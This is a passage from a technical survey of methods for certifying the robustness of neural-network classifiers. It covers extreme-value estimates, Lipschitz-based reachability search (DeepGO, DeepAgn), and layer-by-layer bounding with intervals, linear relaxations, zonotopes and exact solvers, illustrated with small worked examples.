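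The extrapolation relies on assumptions that we can't fully check from the data. Gruffaz and colleagues assume that the tail settles quickly into its limiting shape. They note that this fails for some familiar distributions, such as the log-normal, and call their analysis an optimistic scenario. Extreme value theory also can't correct for regions missing from the sampled distribution. In the two-cluster example, even a perfect fit to the margins would give a minimum of 0.537, because that is the true minimum for the distribution we sampled.

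*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) combines an extreme-value fit with a Lipschitz constant. The method measures distances between a network's internal representations of images, which are the numbers the network computes just before choosing a class. For each class, it fits a distribution to the largest distances between examples and their near neighbours, and uses that distribution to set a radius r. The classifier declines to answer if an input's representation is farther than r from the training examples of its predicted class. For each pair of classes, the method also fits a distribution to the smallest distances between examples, which gives a separation D.

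Suppose an attacker perturbs a training image, and the classifier accepts the result as a different class. The representation must have moved from its starting point to within r of an example that is at least D away, so it moved by at least D − r. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the representation, the perturbation has a size of at least

(D − r) / K

For example, if D is 5, r is 2 and K is 10, the perturbation must be at least 0.3. The bound is useful only if D exceeds r, and Atienza and colleagues acknowledge that it may not at high confidence levels. The bound also holds only with a stated probability. That probability applies to randomly drawn examples, but an attacker can pick the image closest to another class. The researchers' experiments used a simple single-step gradient attack, so they are not a severe test of the guarantee.

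### Searching for the boundary from each input

Perturbed inputs are a problem for all sampling guarantees because an attacker chooses them deliberately. If only one input in a billion has a small margin, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can use the gradient to find it.

A Lipschitz constant lets us extend what we know about each sampled input to nearby inputs. In the two-cluster example, the inputs at 0.2 and 0.8 each have the certified safe radius of 0.269 calculated earlier, so only the strip from 0.469 to 0.531, which contains the boundary, is left unchecked. In high dimensions, the unchecked part is far larger. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) argue that turning a probabilistic guarantee into a certain one requires extra assumptions, such as a Lipschitz bound, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

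Another option is to search between the data points. Repeated halving would only lower the estimate of ℓ to its true value of 0, so the distance from each input to the boundary is more useful.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the distance from an input to the nearest class boundary by searching along a straight line. For an input x of class c and a rival class j, they calculate the gradient of the score difference f_c − f_j at x, then move against it until the two scores tie. Their Closest Boundary method does this for every rival, which takes 999 searches in a network with 1,000 classes, and keeps the shortest distance. Their Fast Outer Boundary method runs only one search, using the difference between c's score and the highest rival score at each point.

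The search ends at a tie, which is on the boundary, so the distance it gives can't be less than the true distance to the boundary. It can be more, because the gradient at x may not point to the nearest part of a curved boundary. For example, suppose an input has two numbers, u and v, and c's lead is 1 − u − v². From u = 0 and v = 0.5, the straight-line search reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.457, but the nearest boundary point is 0.442 away.

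Brau and colleagues prove that this error is bounded for inputs close enough to the boundary. How close depends on the first and second derivatives of the classifier, which measure how sharply the boundary can bend. Within that range, they can convert the search distance into a lower bound on the size of any adversarial perturbation. But they estimate the range from experiments, so the lower bound is only as reliable as that estimate. When they tested the bound with strong attacks, they found no adversarial examples below it.

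### Robustness distributions

We can avoid this uncertainty by running a verifier on the neighbourhood of each sampled input. The result for that input covers every perturbation up to the chosen size, and we need statistics only to generalise from the sampled inputs to others. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* describes a statistical test of this general kind, which accepts a network if its estimated risk of non-robustness is low enough with high confidence. The test requires an input distribution that stays far enough from the true boundaries between classes, where even a perfect classifier must change its output.

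Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), measure a safe radius for each image instead of only checking whether it is safe at one radius. They run a verifier at several perturbation sizes in parallel. When the verifier proves one size safe, they can skip the smaller sizes, and when it finds an adversarial example, they can skip the larger ones. The image's certified radius is the largest L∞ perturbation size that the verifier proves safe.

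For 11 of 12 fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, a statistical test supported the hypothesis that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has no positive minimum, so if the fit is right, some images lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

They also found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images. The usual objection to training data may therefore matter less for these distances than for confidences, at least in small networks that classify digits. The log-normal pattern did not hold for most of the networks they trained to resist attacks. For colour photographs and traffic signs, verification was often too slow to measure the radii precisely.

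Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin* (2025), summarise such a distribution by a low quantile, such as the radius that 95% of correctly classified images reach or exceed. They call this the robustness margin, although it is a distance and not a difference between scores. They estimate it in two ways:

- **From the ranked radii.** The binomial distribution shows which two ranks should enclose the quantile. With 200 images, a 95% interval for the 5% quantile runs from the 5th smallest radius to the 17th smallest.
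- **From a log-normal fit.** This uses the mean and spread of the logarithms of all the radii, so it needs less data if the fit is good.

They tested both methods on three networks that classify digits, using up to 1,000 verified images per network. They repeatedly drew samples of between 10 and 850 radii and checked which network appeared more robust. The ranked method needed at least 200 radii to identify the more robust network reliably, while the log-normal fit needed about 100. With too few radii, both methods usually returned overlapping intervals rather than picking the wrong network.

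The earlier formula explains why the ranked method was unreliable below 20 radii. With 20 randomly chosen images, there is a 36% chance that every radius is above the true 5% quantile, which makes the whole interval too high. This chance is above 5% for any sample of fewer than 59 images, so samples that small can't provide a genuine 95% interval. The log-normal fit can be more precise with so few images only because it assumes a shape for the tail, and Bosman and colleagues' results suggest this assumption is often wrong for networks trained to resist attacks.

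### Inputs far from the data

Unfamiliar inputs often don't have low margins, so a threshold taken from test data can fail to reject them.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU networks almost always give high confidences far from their training data. If we keep moving away from the data in one direction, the ReLU units eventually stop switching on and off. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the network is from then on a single linear function plus a constant. The differences between the logits then usually grow in proportion to the distance, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. The toy classifier's normal inputs all lie between 0 and 1, but given x = 5, it would return B with a confidence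 of 0.99999998.

Pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. But a network can still be very confident about an image unlike any it was trained on, so Hein and colleagues proposed training it to give low confidence on images far from the training data. They report that this worked without increasing the error on normal test images.

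Researchers are still trying to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The 2023 paper on far-away data adds an extra class whose confidence overtakes the others as the input moves away from the training data. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) uses artificial inputs for half of each training batch, as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, and trains the network to give every class equal confidence on them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings, dating back to 2016, against treating softmax outputs as a measure of a network's uncertainty.

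Overlap in the network's final layer, where unfamiliar inputs can produce the same features as familiar ones, may be a larger cause of failure than rising confidence at a distance. Pearce and colleagues found this in 2021, according to a summary in *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026). Two inputs with identical final-layer features also get identical confidences and margins, so no threshold on those scores can accept one and reject the other.

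## Searching a region for the smallest margin with proved error

Training and test data can only give an upper bound on ℓ, but the safety theorem requires a value that is not too high. Wicker and colleagues mention a second option, computing ℓ "with provable guarantees by reachability analysis". They cite DeepGO, a tool that Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) introduced in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. DeepGO searches a region of inputs for the lowest and highest values of a function of the network's outputs. It can find the smallest margin in the region, which is enough to tell whether the class changes there, but it doesn't compute ℓ.

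### The reachable interval

The user picks a region and a function o that turns the network's outputs into one number. The region is a box, meaning that each number in the input has its own lower and upper limit. Ruan and colleagues define the reachable interval [l, u] under an error tolerance ε by two conditions:

l ≥ (lowest value of o in the region) − ε

u ≤ (highest value of o in the region) + ε

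These conditions prevent the interval from being too wide, but not from being too narrow. For example, setting both l and u to the value of o at a single input would satisfy them. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, fix this by requiring l and u to be within ε of the true lowest and highest values. Here ε is an error in the output, not the size of a perturbation. Since l can still be up to ε too high, a safety claim has to allow for that error.

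The interval is called reachable because a continuous function on a connected region takes every value between its lowest and its highest.

If o is the confidence in one class, the interval shows how far that confidence can fall. For the toy classifier on inputs from 0.1 to 0.4, the confidence in A runs from 0.599 to 0.832, so it stays above 1/2 and the class can't change. In a network with more than two classes, a lowest confidence of 0.45 would not show whether the class can change. If o is the margin of the original class, its lowest value shows whether the class can change for any number of classes. For the toy classifier, the margin runs from 0.197 to 0.664.

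Ruan and colleagues call a region safe if the largest lead that any class has over the original class c never exceeds 0 there. Their printed formula includes c itself, whose lead is always 0, so the maximum can't be negative even in a very safe region. Excluding c from the maximum gives the margin with its sign reversed.

### Building a lower envelope

Suppose we know a Lipschitz constant L for the margin g, obtained by one of the methods described earlier. If the margin at an input y is g(y), then the margin at any other input x is at least g(y) − L · |x − y|. The graph of this bound has a peak at y and straight sides. Evaluating the margin at several inputs gives several such bounds. Taking the highest bound at each x gives a sawtooth line, called the lower envelope, that never rises above the true margin. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order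 Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, credit this method to Piyavskii and Shubert, who published it separately in 1972.

For a region from a to b, the search works as follows.

1. Run the network at a and b.
2. Find the lowest point of the envelope. Between neighbouring evaluated inputs y₁ and y₂, it is at (y₁ + y₂)/2 + (g(y₁) − g(y₂))/(2L), and its height is (g(y₁) + g(y₂))/2 − L(y₂ − y₁)/2.
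3. The lowest height is a lower bound on the smallest margin. The lowest margin found so far is an upper bound. If the two are within ε of each other, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the network at the envelope's lowest point, add the new peak and return to step 2.

The toy classifier's margin has a slope of at most 2, because the confidence in A can fall at a rate of 1 while the confidence in B rises at the same rate. On the region from 0.1 to 0.4, the search goes like this:

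| Run | Input | Margin | Lower bound after the run | Upper bound after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.664 and 0.197 | 0.131 | 0.1974 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.261 | 0.1956 | 0.1974 |
| 4 | 0.334 | 0.320 | 0.1956 | 0.1974 |
| 5 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 0.1973 | 0.1974 |

Two runs prove that the margin is at least 0.131 everywhere in the region. The third run raises this bound to 0.196, compared with a true minimum of 0.197. It also splits the lowest dip in the envelope into two equally deep dips. The fourth run removes one, but the bound stays the same because the other remains until the fifth run removes it.

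Each run replaces a dip with new ones, halfway between the old dip's value and the margin measured there. In the third run, the dip was at 0.131 and the margin was 0.261, so the new dips were at 0.196.

The number of runs also has an upper bound. Until the search stops, the lowest dip is more than ε below every margin found so far. Because the envelope has slope L, the next run, at that dip, is more than ε/L from every input already evaluated. A region of length b − a therefore needs at most about L(b − a)/ε runs. For the toy region with ε = 0.01, the bound is about 60 runs, but the search stops after three.

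### Positive, negative and undecided bounds

If the lower bound is above 0, the original class has the highest score everywhere in the region, and the search can stop even if the two bounds are still far apart. If the upper bound is below 0, the search has run the network on an input where another class scores higher, which is an adversarial example. A negative lower bound alone means only that the search has not yet ruled out an adversarial example.

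The toy region from 0 to 0.45 starts out undecided because the envelope dips to −0.019 between the ends, where the margins are 0.762 and 0.100. A third run, at 0.390, gives a margin of 0.216 and raises the lower bound to 0.098, which proves that the whole region is in class A. The grid of Wu and colleagues needed ten runs for the same region because its spacing was the same everywhere, whereas the envelope method takes long steps where the margin is large.

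Some regions stay undecided however long the search runs. For example, the smallest margin in the region from 0 to 0.5 is exactly 0. The lower bound approaches 0 from below, and the upper bound is 0 from the start. If the search stops at a tolerance ε, a region can also stay undecided whenever its smallest margin is within ε of 0. Ruan and colleagues state an error of 2ε for their safety decision.

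### Nesting the searches

DeepGO handles the many input values of an image by nesting one search inside another. With two inputs u and v, the outer search looks for the u with the smallest margin, and it evaluates each u by running a complete inner search over v. The outer search can use the same Lipschitz constant L as the inner one, because moving u by some distance changes the margin at each v by at most L times that distance, so the smallest margin over v can't change by more than that either.

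In the earlier example, the lead is 1 − u − v². Suppose both u and v vary between 0 and 0.5, so the slope is at most 1 in each direction. Three runs over v give a proved lower bound on the lead of 0.742 at u = 0, and three more give 0.242 at u = 0.5. The lowest point of the outer envelope is then 0.242, so six runs are enough to prove that the lead is at least 0.242 across the whole square. The true minimum is 0.25, in the corner where both inputs are 0.5.

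Ruan and colleagues prove that the nested bounds converge to the true minimum, and that the total error is the sum of the errors of the searches. To keep the total error within 0.05 across eight nested searches, each can have an error of about 0.006.

However, nesting multiplies the number of runs. If each search takes five runs, eight nested searches take 5^8 = 390,625. DeepGO reduces this number with an adaptive scheme that keeps many one-dimensional searches open and continues the most promising one, but no scheme avoids the growth in general. Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that vary. They show how to turn any 3-SAT formula, a standard hard logic puzzle, into a small network whose lowest output shows whether the formula has a solution.

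Bachoc and colleagues found how the cost depends on the function itself. Adapted to a minimum, the number of runs needed to prove an answer to within ε is nearly proportional to the integral, over the region, of

1 / (g(x) − smallest margin + ε)^d

where d is the number of inputs that vary. Places where the margin is far above its minimum cost little. The worst case is a completely flat function, which needs about (L/ε)^d runs. A single run finds its minimum, but proving that there isn't a narrow dip somewhere takes a grid over the entire region. This is awkward for verification, because a network that barely reacts to a perturbation is the kind we would most like to certify. A safety proof can at least use a coarse tolerance when the margin is large, since it only has to rule out dips below 0.

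*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar upper limit on the number of boxes for a search that repeatedly splits a box in two. For eight inputs between 0 and 1, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is about 10^14 boxes. An easy function may need far fewer, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

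### DeepGO's experiments

Ruan and colleagues first compared DeepGO with two older verifiers, SHERLOCK and Reluplex, which translate the network's weights into constraints. On a network with 1,000 hidden units, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds and SHERLOCK almost eight minutes. On one with six layers, DeepGO took 15.1 seconds and SHERLOCK almost ten minutes. Reluplex ran out of time on four of the six test networks. Ruan and colleagues took the SHERLOCK and Reluplex times from an earlier publication that used a faster computer, so the difference in hardware favored those two verifiers. But all six networks had only two inputs, the setting that suits nested search best.

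They then trained seven networks, with between 5 and 19 layers, on handwritten digits from MNIST shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks' accuracies were between 95% and 99%. For each network, they analysed 20 images and four patches of eight pixels. Every pixel in a patch could take any value from 0 to 1, while the other 188 pixels in the image stayed fixed. The tolerance was 0.05.

The shallowest network recognised one of the images, a 0, with 99.95% confidence. When the eight pixels of one patch varied, DeepGO gave a reachable interval of 74.36% to 99.98% for that confidence. The other nine classes could therefore total at most 25.64%, so the class could not change. Even if we subtract the tolerance, the confidence is at least 69.36% and the margin at least 0.387. The result covers extreme changes to those eight pixels, such as from black to white, but no change to the others, so it does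 not cover a faint change to the whole image.

For a picture of a 9 and a different patch, one network's interval was 94.2% to 100%. The 19-layer network's interval was 1.8% to 100%, and it classified the worst image as an 8. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and patch.

Ruan and colleagues also rank networks by the width of the interval, calling a network more robust if its interval is narrower. Like the confidence gap, this width depends on the softmax temperature. For the toy classifier over the region from 0.1 to 0.4, the interval for class A is 0.018 wide at a temperature of 0.1, 0.233 at 1 and 0.030 at 10.

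"Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees" describes DeepGO's performance as independent of network size, since the search uses only the network's outputs. That is true of the search itself, but a larger network takes longer to run, and the proved bounds on the Lipschitz constant L tend to loosen as layers are added. With d inputs, doubling the value used for L can multiply the number of runs by 2^d.

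DeepGO can avoid a loose L by estimating it during the search. It multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated inputs by a factor η slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the evaluated inputs fill the region. But the search stops after finitely many runs, which can be before the estimate is large enough. Suppose the margin is 0.5 at both ends of a region and −0.5 in the middle. The first two runs, at the ends, give a slope of 0, so the estimate of L is 0 and the envelope is a flat line at 0.5. The lower and upper bounds are then equal, and the search reports the region as safe without running the network in the middle.

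The MNIST intervals may rest on such estimates. Even for a nearly flat confidence with L = 1, the formula (L/ε)^d gives about 26 billion runs for eight pixels, and the study included 560 analyses. It is hard to see how the laptop that the researchers used for the speed comparison could have completed these analyses with constants large enough to be proved upper bounds. If the constants came from sampled slopes, 74.36% is a good estimate of the lowest confidence but not a guarantee.

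### Searching inputs and searching pairs

DeepGO evaluates the network at one input at a time, but ℓ is defined on pairs of inputs. To compute ℓ, a search would have to vary x and x′ together, which for a patch of eight pixels means sixteen variables instead of eight. It would also have to cover only the pairs whose two inputs are in different classes, and these pairs don't form a box and aren't known in advance. In any case, ℓ is 0 or undefined for a continuous network on a connected region.

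Ruan and colleagues apply their method to output ranges, safety and comparisons of robustness. They list the minimum confidence gap ℓ among the assumptions behind other researchers' guarantees, but don't claim to compute it.

Two DeepGO searches do give ℓ in one case, when the domain consists of two separate boxes and we have proved that each contains a single class. For the toy classifier, the boxes could be 0–0.4 and 0.6–1. The confidence in A runs from 0.599 to 0.881 in the first box and from 0.119 to 0.401 in the second. The closest values are 0.599 and 0.401, which gives the ℓ of about 0.20 found earlier. If the two confidence ranges overlapped, ℓ would be 0, since both boxes would reach the same confidence.

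For an ordinary neighbourhood, ℓ is unnecessary because a positive lower bound on the smallest margin directly proves that the neighbourhood is safe, with no grid to search afterwards. Some later verifiers solve problems with two inputs, but they look for a confidence threshold rather than ℓ.

### DeepAgn and the unknown constant

Zhang and colleagues developed DeepGO into DeepAgn, which treats the network as a black box and uses only its confidences. They prove that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, also have a Lipschitz constant if the inputs are bounded. The proof unrolls the network into an ordinary one with a layer for each step. DeepAgn can therefore analyse recurrent and hybrid networks as well as ordinary classifiers. It can also use binary search to look for the true safe radius, running a reachability analysis at one radius and then trying a larger or smaller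 one depending on the result.

On recurrent networks that read digits, DeepAgn computed much larger safe radii than POPQORN, a verifier that uses the network's weights. For one network, the average safe radius was 0.523 with DeepAgn and 0.020 with POPQORN, while an attack succeeded at an average radius of 0.843. DeepAgn was often slower, taking 254 seconds on a small recurrent network where POPQORN took 1.3 seconds.

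However, POPQORN's radius is a proved lower bound, while the accuracy of DeepAgn's depends on its value of L, which it gets from sampled slopes, as DeepGO does. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong L by fixing it at different values. DeepAgn returned a false safe radius with L = 0.1 and the correct one with L at 1 or more, but larger values took longer. They also report that the running time grew exponentially with the number of pixels that varied.

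Another of their tests used a network that sorts one-second sound clips, each made up of 8,000 numbers, into 35 categories. They varied seven of the numbers. They describe the network as safe for changes of 0.1 and 0.2 and unsafe for 0.3, but give 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius. If both statements use the same scale, they can't both be right, because a network that is safe at 0.2 has a maximum safe radius of at least 0.2.

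A black-box method still needs a known Lipschitz constant L to guarantee its error bound, because the points it evaluates, like CLEVER's samples, can miss a narrow, steep region. Bachoc and colleagues assume that L is known, and they note that their results suggest no certified method could adapt to an unknown L.

### Later methods with proved constants

Varying a few physical quantities instead of many pixels can keep the search feasible. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) searches over geometric transformations of an image, so the search has one dimension per transformation setting, regardless of image size. Like DeepAgn, it estimates L from the slopes between evaluated points, so its lower bound is also an estimate.

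Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, instead derive L from a formula. They study how a picture of a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway, changes when the camera moves. Geometry gives each pixel's brightness as an explicit function of variables such as the camera's angle, so they can bound that function's slope exactly. They first fit straight-line bounds to sampled brightness values, which may be slightly wrong between the samples. A Lipschitz search then finds the largest error to within ε, and they shift the lines by that amount plus ε to make them sound. A separate verifier uses these bounds to check the network. The search itself doesn't use the network, so L describes the camera and the image.

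Researchers now usually derive the network's L from its weights. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) derives L for the difference between each pair of outputs, using a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) also bounds how fast the slope can change. Its method, HITAB, applies only to smooth networks, so not to those with ReLU units.

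The toy classifier shows what this adds. The region from 0.1 to 0.4 has its centre at 0.25, where the margin is 0.462, and extends 0.15 to either side. With L = 2 alone, one run at the centre proves a margin of at least 0.462 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.162. But the slope at the centre is only 1.573, and it changes at a rate of at most 3.08. Using both facts, the lower bound is

0.462 − 1.573 × 0.15 − ½ × 3.08 × 0.15² = 0.192

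which is close to the true 0.197 after a single run. HITAB can add a third level, which uses the curvature at the centre and a limit on how fast the curvature changes. For this region, the third level gives 0.184, which is worse than the second. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that it is sure to help only within a certain distance of the centre, here about 0.03. They therefore calculate all three bounds and keep the best. If the result is undecided, a search can split the region and repeat the calculation on the smaller pieces, where the higher-level bounds are at their strongest.

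The verifier for ReLU networks in *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) keeps DeepGO's stopping rule but replaces its search. It tightens a lower and an upper bound until they are within ε of each other, or until it can stop early. It gets the upper bound by solving an optimisation problem that represents the network exactly. On digits and small colour photographs, these upper bounds were much tighter than those from a standard gradient attack. The verifier splits the problem according to which ReLU units are on or off, and it needs no Lipschitz constant. It requires access to the weights, however, which DeepAgn was designed not to need.

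## Bounding the margin layer by layer

A verifier that can read a network's weights doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, and it doesn't need to evaluate the network at one input after another as DeepGO does. It can start from a whole set of inputs, work out which values the first layer can produce on that set, pass those values to the second layer, and continue to the output. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, call the set of outputs that a network can really give the reachable set. They consider exact computation infeasible even for tiny networks, so they enclose the reachable set in a larger one. If the margin is positive throughout the larger set, the class can't change. (They also compute smaller sets that lie inside the reachable set. An output with a negative margin in one of those proves that an adversarial example exists.)

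These methods usually bound logits, because a positive logit margin rules out a class change just as a positive confidence margin does, and it involves no exponentials.

A network with two inputs and two classes is enough to compare the methods. Its logit margin is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and the region to verify contains every input with x₁ and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. This is the neighbourhood of (0.5, 0.5) with an L∞ distance of 0.1. The margin at the centre is 0.5.

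### Intervals

The simplest method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network.

1. x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and turns the second into 0 to 0.2.
3. The margin is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

No input in the region has a margin of 0.1. The first term is 0.3 only at (0.4, 0.4), where the second is 0. The second term is 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), where the first is 0.5. Interval arithmetic combines the two worst cases even though they occur at different inputs. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants has the same weakness. In L∞, the first layer and the final subtraction can each double a distance, so the product is 4, and the bound is again 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.1.

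We can tighten the bound by cutting the region into pieces. If we cut it at x₁ = 0.5, intervals give a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin in both halves. If we cut it at x₂ = 0.5 instead, the bound in the half with the smaller x₂ is still 0.1, so the overall bound doesn't improve. Choosing good cuts is hard when an image has thousands of inputs.

### Linear relaxations

Intervals lose the connection between a unit and the inputs. A linear relaxation keeps part of it by enclosing each unit between linear functions.

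In the example, the first ReLU unit is always on, so it is already linear. The second is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Write v for x₁ − x₂. For v between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(v) is at least 0, at least v, and at most v/2 + 0.1, the straight line that joins its two end values. These three lines enclose a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. The margin subtracts the second unit, so a lower bound needs the upper line:

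margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − ((x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1) = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.6

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals 0.2. The bound is still too low because v is 0 at that point, where the line gives 0.1 and ReLU gives 0.

The CROWN family of methods applies this idea to deep networks. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with a line until only the inputs remain. If a unit adds to the margin, its line must lie below ReLU, as any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 does. For example, when v lies between −0.2 and 0.2, slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.1 on ReLU(v) − v/2, whereas a slope of 1/2 gives 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent. Stopping early can leave the bound looser but not false, because every slope in the range gives a valid bound.

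### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a set defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Each point in the set is the centre plus a linear combination of the generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Our region is x₁ = 0.5 + 0.1s and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1t, where s and t are the coefficients. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. The two units receive 0.5 + 0.1s + 0.1t and 0.1s − 0.1t, and the shared coefficients preserve how these two values depend on each other.

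ReLU can bend the set into a shape that no zonotope matches. A common remedy is to enclose the unstable unit in the band from v/2 to v/2 + 0.1 and describe the position within the band with a new coefficient r. The margin becomes

0.45 + 0.05s + 0.15t − 0.05r

and its minimum is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, as with the triangle.

Kopetzki and Günnemann split the set where a ReLU input changes sign and enclose each piece in its own zonotope, shortening the generators where possible. In the example, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.5 on the piece where x₁ is larger, and x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 on the other. The generators can't be shortened here, so both zonotopes still cover the whole square. Both formulas give at least 0.3 on the square, and this is the exact minimum because the margin at (0.4, 0.4) is 0.3. Each unstable unit can double the number of pieces, so Kopetzki and Günnemann also describe an extension that caps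 the number but gives looser bounds.

Star sets add linear constraints on the coefficients. With the constraint s ≥ t, a star set can represent the half of the square where x₁ ≥ x₂, which a zonotope can't do because that half is a triangle and a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. A verifier that follows both halves gets the exact reachable set. If the region is unsafe, the tool NNV can use the exact calculation to construct the complete set of adversarial inputs instead of a single example. This precision takes more computation, because finding the range of a number over a star set requires solving a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Over a zonotope, we only add up the absolute values of the coefficients.

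### Exact methods

Mixed-integer programming represents each unstable unit with a variable z that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If w is the output of the second unit, the constraints are

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ 0.2z and w ≤ v + 0.2(1 − z)

Setting z to 1 makes w equal v, and setting it to 0 makes w equal 0. The solver then finds the exact minimum margin, 0.3. If z can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe the triangle, and the minimum returns to 0.2. The 0.2s in the constraints are the limits on v from interval arithmetic, so even the exact method relies on a rougher method to start.

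Branch and bound reaches the exact answer by splitting the problem into branches. It computes a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If that bound isn't positive, it picks an unstable unit and bounds the "on" and "off" cases separately. It discards each branch whose lower bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest. One split is enough for our example, but a network with u unstable units can need up to 2^u branches. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, combines this search with fast linear bounds on a graphics processor.

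The number of unstable units depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. One set of competition problems, Relusplitter, uses networks rewritten to have more unstable units but the same outputs, which makes the proofs harder.

The table compares the results for the example and shows the largest L∞ neighbourhood of (0.5, 0.5) in which each method can prove that the class stays the same.

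| Method | Margin proved for d = 0.1 | Confidence proved for d = 0.1 | Safe for d below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.125 |
| Triangle, or one zonotope | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.167 |
| Exact | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.25 |

The confidences come from 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), which is exact for two classes. The confidence at the centre is 0.622. It has to fall by 0.122 before the class can change, and the exact method proves that it falls by at most 0.048 anywhere in the region.

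### From logits to confidences

With more than two classes, a logit margin no longer determines the confidence. If the winner leads the runner-up by m in a network with K classes, its confidence can be anywhere between

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

For a given logit margin, the top class's confidence is lowest when all the other classes tie, and it approaches its upper limit when all of them except the runner-up have almost no confidence. With a margin of 0.3 and ten classes, it lies between 0.130 and 0.574. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) traces these bounds to Athavale and colleagues, who verify confident predictions over all inputs.

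A tighter bound has to account for the winner's leads over all its rivals together. Suppose a network has three classes, and the winner's leads over the other two each vary between 0.3 and 1.1 but always add up to 1.4. If we know only that both leads are at least 0.3, we can prove only that the winner's confidence is at least 0.403. But when one lead is 0.3, the other must be 1.1, so the true minimum confidence is 0.482.

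Convex softmax bounds can use this kind of information. The winner's confidence is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum runs over its rivals. For leads between 0.3 and 1.1, the curve e^(−lead) lies below the line that joins its ends. Replacing each exponential with its line makes the denominator linear and never too small, so the resulting confidence is never too high. One divided by a positive linear function is convex (bowl-shaped), so standard solvers can minimise it reliably. In this example, the sum of the two lines is constant, and the bound is 0.482. Afzal and colleagues credit Wei and colleagues (2023) with developing convex upper and lower bounds on softmax for verification.

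Another option is to keep softmax and solve the whole problem with a nonlinear solver. In *A numerical verification method for multi-class feed-forward neural networks*, Grimm, Tollner and colleagues (2024) express the network as a system of nonlinear equations, so they can use activation functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU. They report that a sigmoid output gives comparable results to softmax and needs only one optimisation run. In general, though, a nonlinear solver can stop at a local minimum, and the value there is a proven lower bound only if a separate proof shows that no lower value exists.

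### Turning a confidence condition into extra layers

Afzal and colleagues wanted existing verifiers to check conditions on confidence without any change to the verifiers' code. They consider several kinds of condition:

- **Relaxed robustness** ignores a class change if the confidence in the new class is below a threshold.
- **Strong robustness** requires an image with high initial confidence to keep both its class and a minimum confidence.
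- **Smoothness** limits how far the confidence in the original class can move from its initial value.

Smoothness bounds the confidence gap between the original image and each perturbed one. An image with a confidence of 0.9 keeps its class if a verifier proves that every gap in the neighbourhood is below 0.4.

The framework first replaces each confidence threshold with a lead in logits. For a relaxed threshold of 90%, the lead is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.197. A class that leads by less than this has a confidence below 90%, whatever the number of classes. But with ten classes, a lead of 2.197 guarantees a confidence of only 50%, so a reported counterexample may fall short of the 90% threshold. We can check this by running the network on the counterexample.

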